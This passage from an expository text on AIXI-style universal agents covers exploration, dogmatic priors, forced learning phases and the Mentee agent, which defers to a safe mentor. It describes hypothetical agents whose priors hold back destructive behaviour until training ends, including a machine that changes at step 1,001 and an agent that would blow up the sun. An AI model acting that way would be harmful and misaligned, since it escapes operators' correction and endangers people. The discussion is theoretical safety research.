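The theorem has to exclude heaven because an agent that already receives nearly the maximum reward has nothing better to look for. Cohen and colleagues add that Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling try everything even if a heaven is within reach. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to jump from a great height to see whether it could fly. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly this way. He thought it unlikely and never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

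Lattimore and Hutter note that such an agent still counts as optimal when trapped in a hell with no exit, because no policy could do better from there. Cohen and colleagues conclude that AIXI's tendency to stop exploring seems reasonable. But the prior determines which risks AIXI avoids, and on a dogmatic machine those risks include every departure from π.

### Would a forced learning phase help?

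Some readers of Leike and Hutter's results proposed separating learning from acting. For an initial period, the operators would override the agent's choices and make it take many different actions. These readers argued that if the period were long enough, agents with different universal priors would come to agree. The operators would let the agent maximize reward only after that. The readers conceded that an absurd prior would require an absurdly long period, so some priors would still be better than others.

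Critics replied that some bad priors survive any such phase. One kind delays the punishment until training is over, as with the machine that starts to check actions at step 1,001. Another kind, which needs no timing, gives great weight to a world that is just like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. Suppose the agent gives this world probability 0.9, expects a reward of 1 forever if it is right and 0 forever if it is wrong, and can expect 0.6 from ordinary life. Blowing up the sun then has an expected value of 0.9, so the agent prefers it. A million steps of training don't change the probabilities, because both worlds predict the same observations until someone blows up the sun, and no operator will do that. This is the bet on the button with the odds reversed, so the agent becomes reckless instead of timid.

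The critics concluded that an agent with a good prior already explores sensibly without the exploration phase, while the phase may not fix a bad prior. The phase would help only with priors in between, and only if designers knew that a certain amount of forced exploration would make them good. Nobody had described such a prior. One reply was that a real computer cannot immediately work out all the consequences of even a perfect prior. At first it would act on a rough approximation, so it would still need time to learn before it could safely act alone.

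The example of the sun shows that forced learning is not a general solution. This objection does not apply where every mistake is reversible, as in a video game that restarts after each loss.

Cohen and colleagues propose a permanent version of the same idea. Their agent, Mentee, usually maximizes expected reward under its prior, but sometimes lets a mentor choose the action. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choices. They proved that if the effective horizon is bounded, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. The proof requires a prior that has finite entropy and gives some weight to the true environment and to the mentor's actual policy. The mentor has to be safe but doesn't have to be skilled. In a simulation of a simple environment where some mistakes are permanent, Mentee did better than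 both a weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

This standard compares the agent, Mentee, with a mentor instead of with the best possible policy, and Mentee meets it under any prior that satisfies the conditions. But the mentor makes only the exploration safe. When Mentee is not exploring, it acts on its prior, and if blowing up the sun looks best under that prior, the mentor's caution does not prevent it.

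### Optimality in two recent papers

Genewein and colleagues call AIXI optimal only relative to its prior, and this holds even on a dogmatic machine. They also write that AIXI "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough about its environment. By Orseau's theorem, this certainty can be misplaced whatever the prior. They note that theorists often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, but that it may matter in practice. As a remedy, they suggest collecting as much interesting data as possible and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. For an agent, the data would have to show the results of actions it has not taken itself.

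*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory of AIXI to agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. These agents start from a Solomonoff prior, which favors simple worlds, and predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Their guarantee is also relative to their beliefs. They converge to approximate equilibria in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, which can still be wrong about actions that no agent takes.
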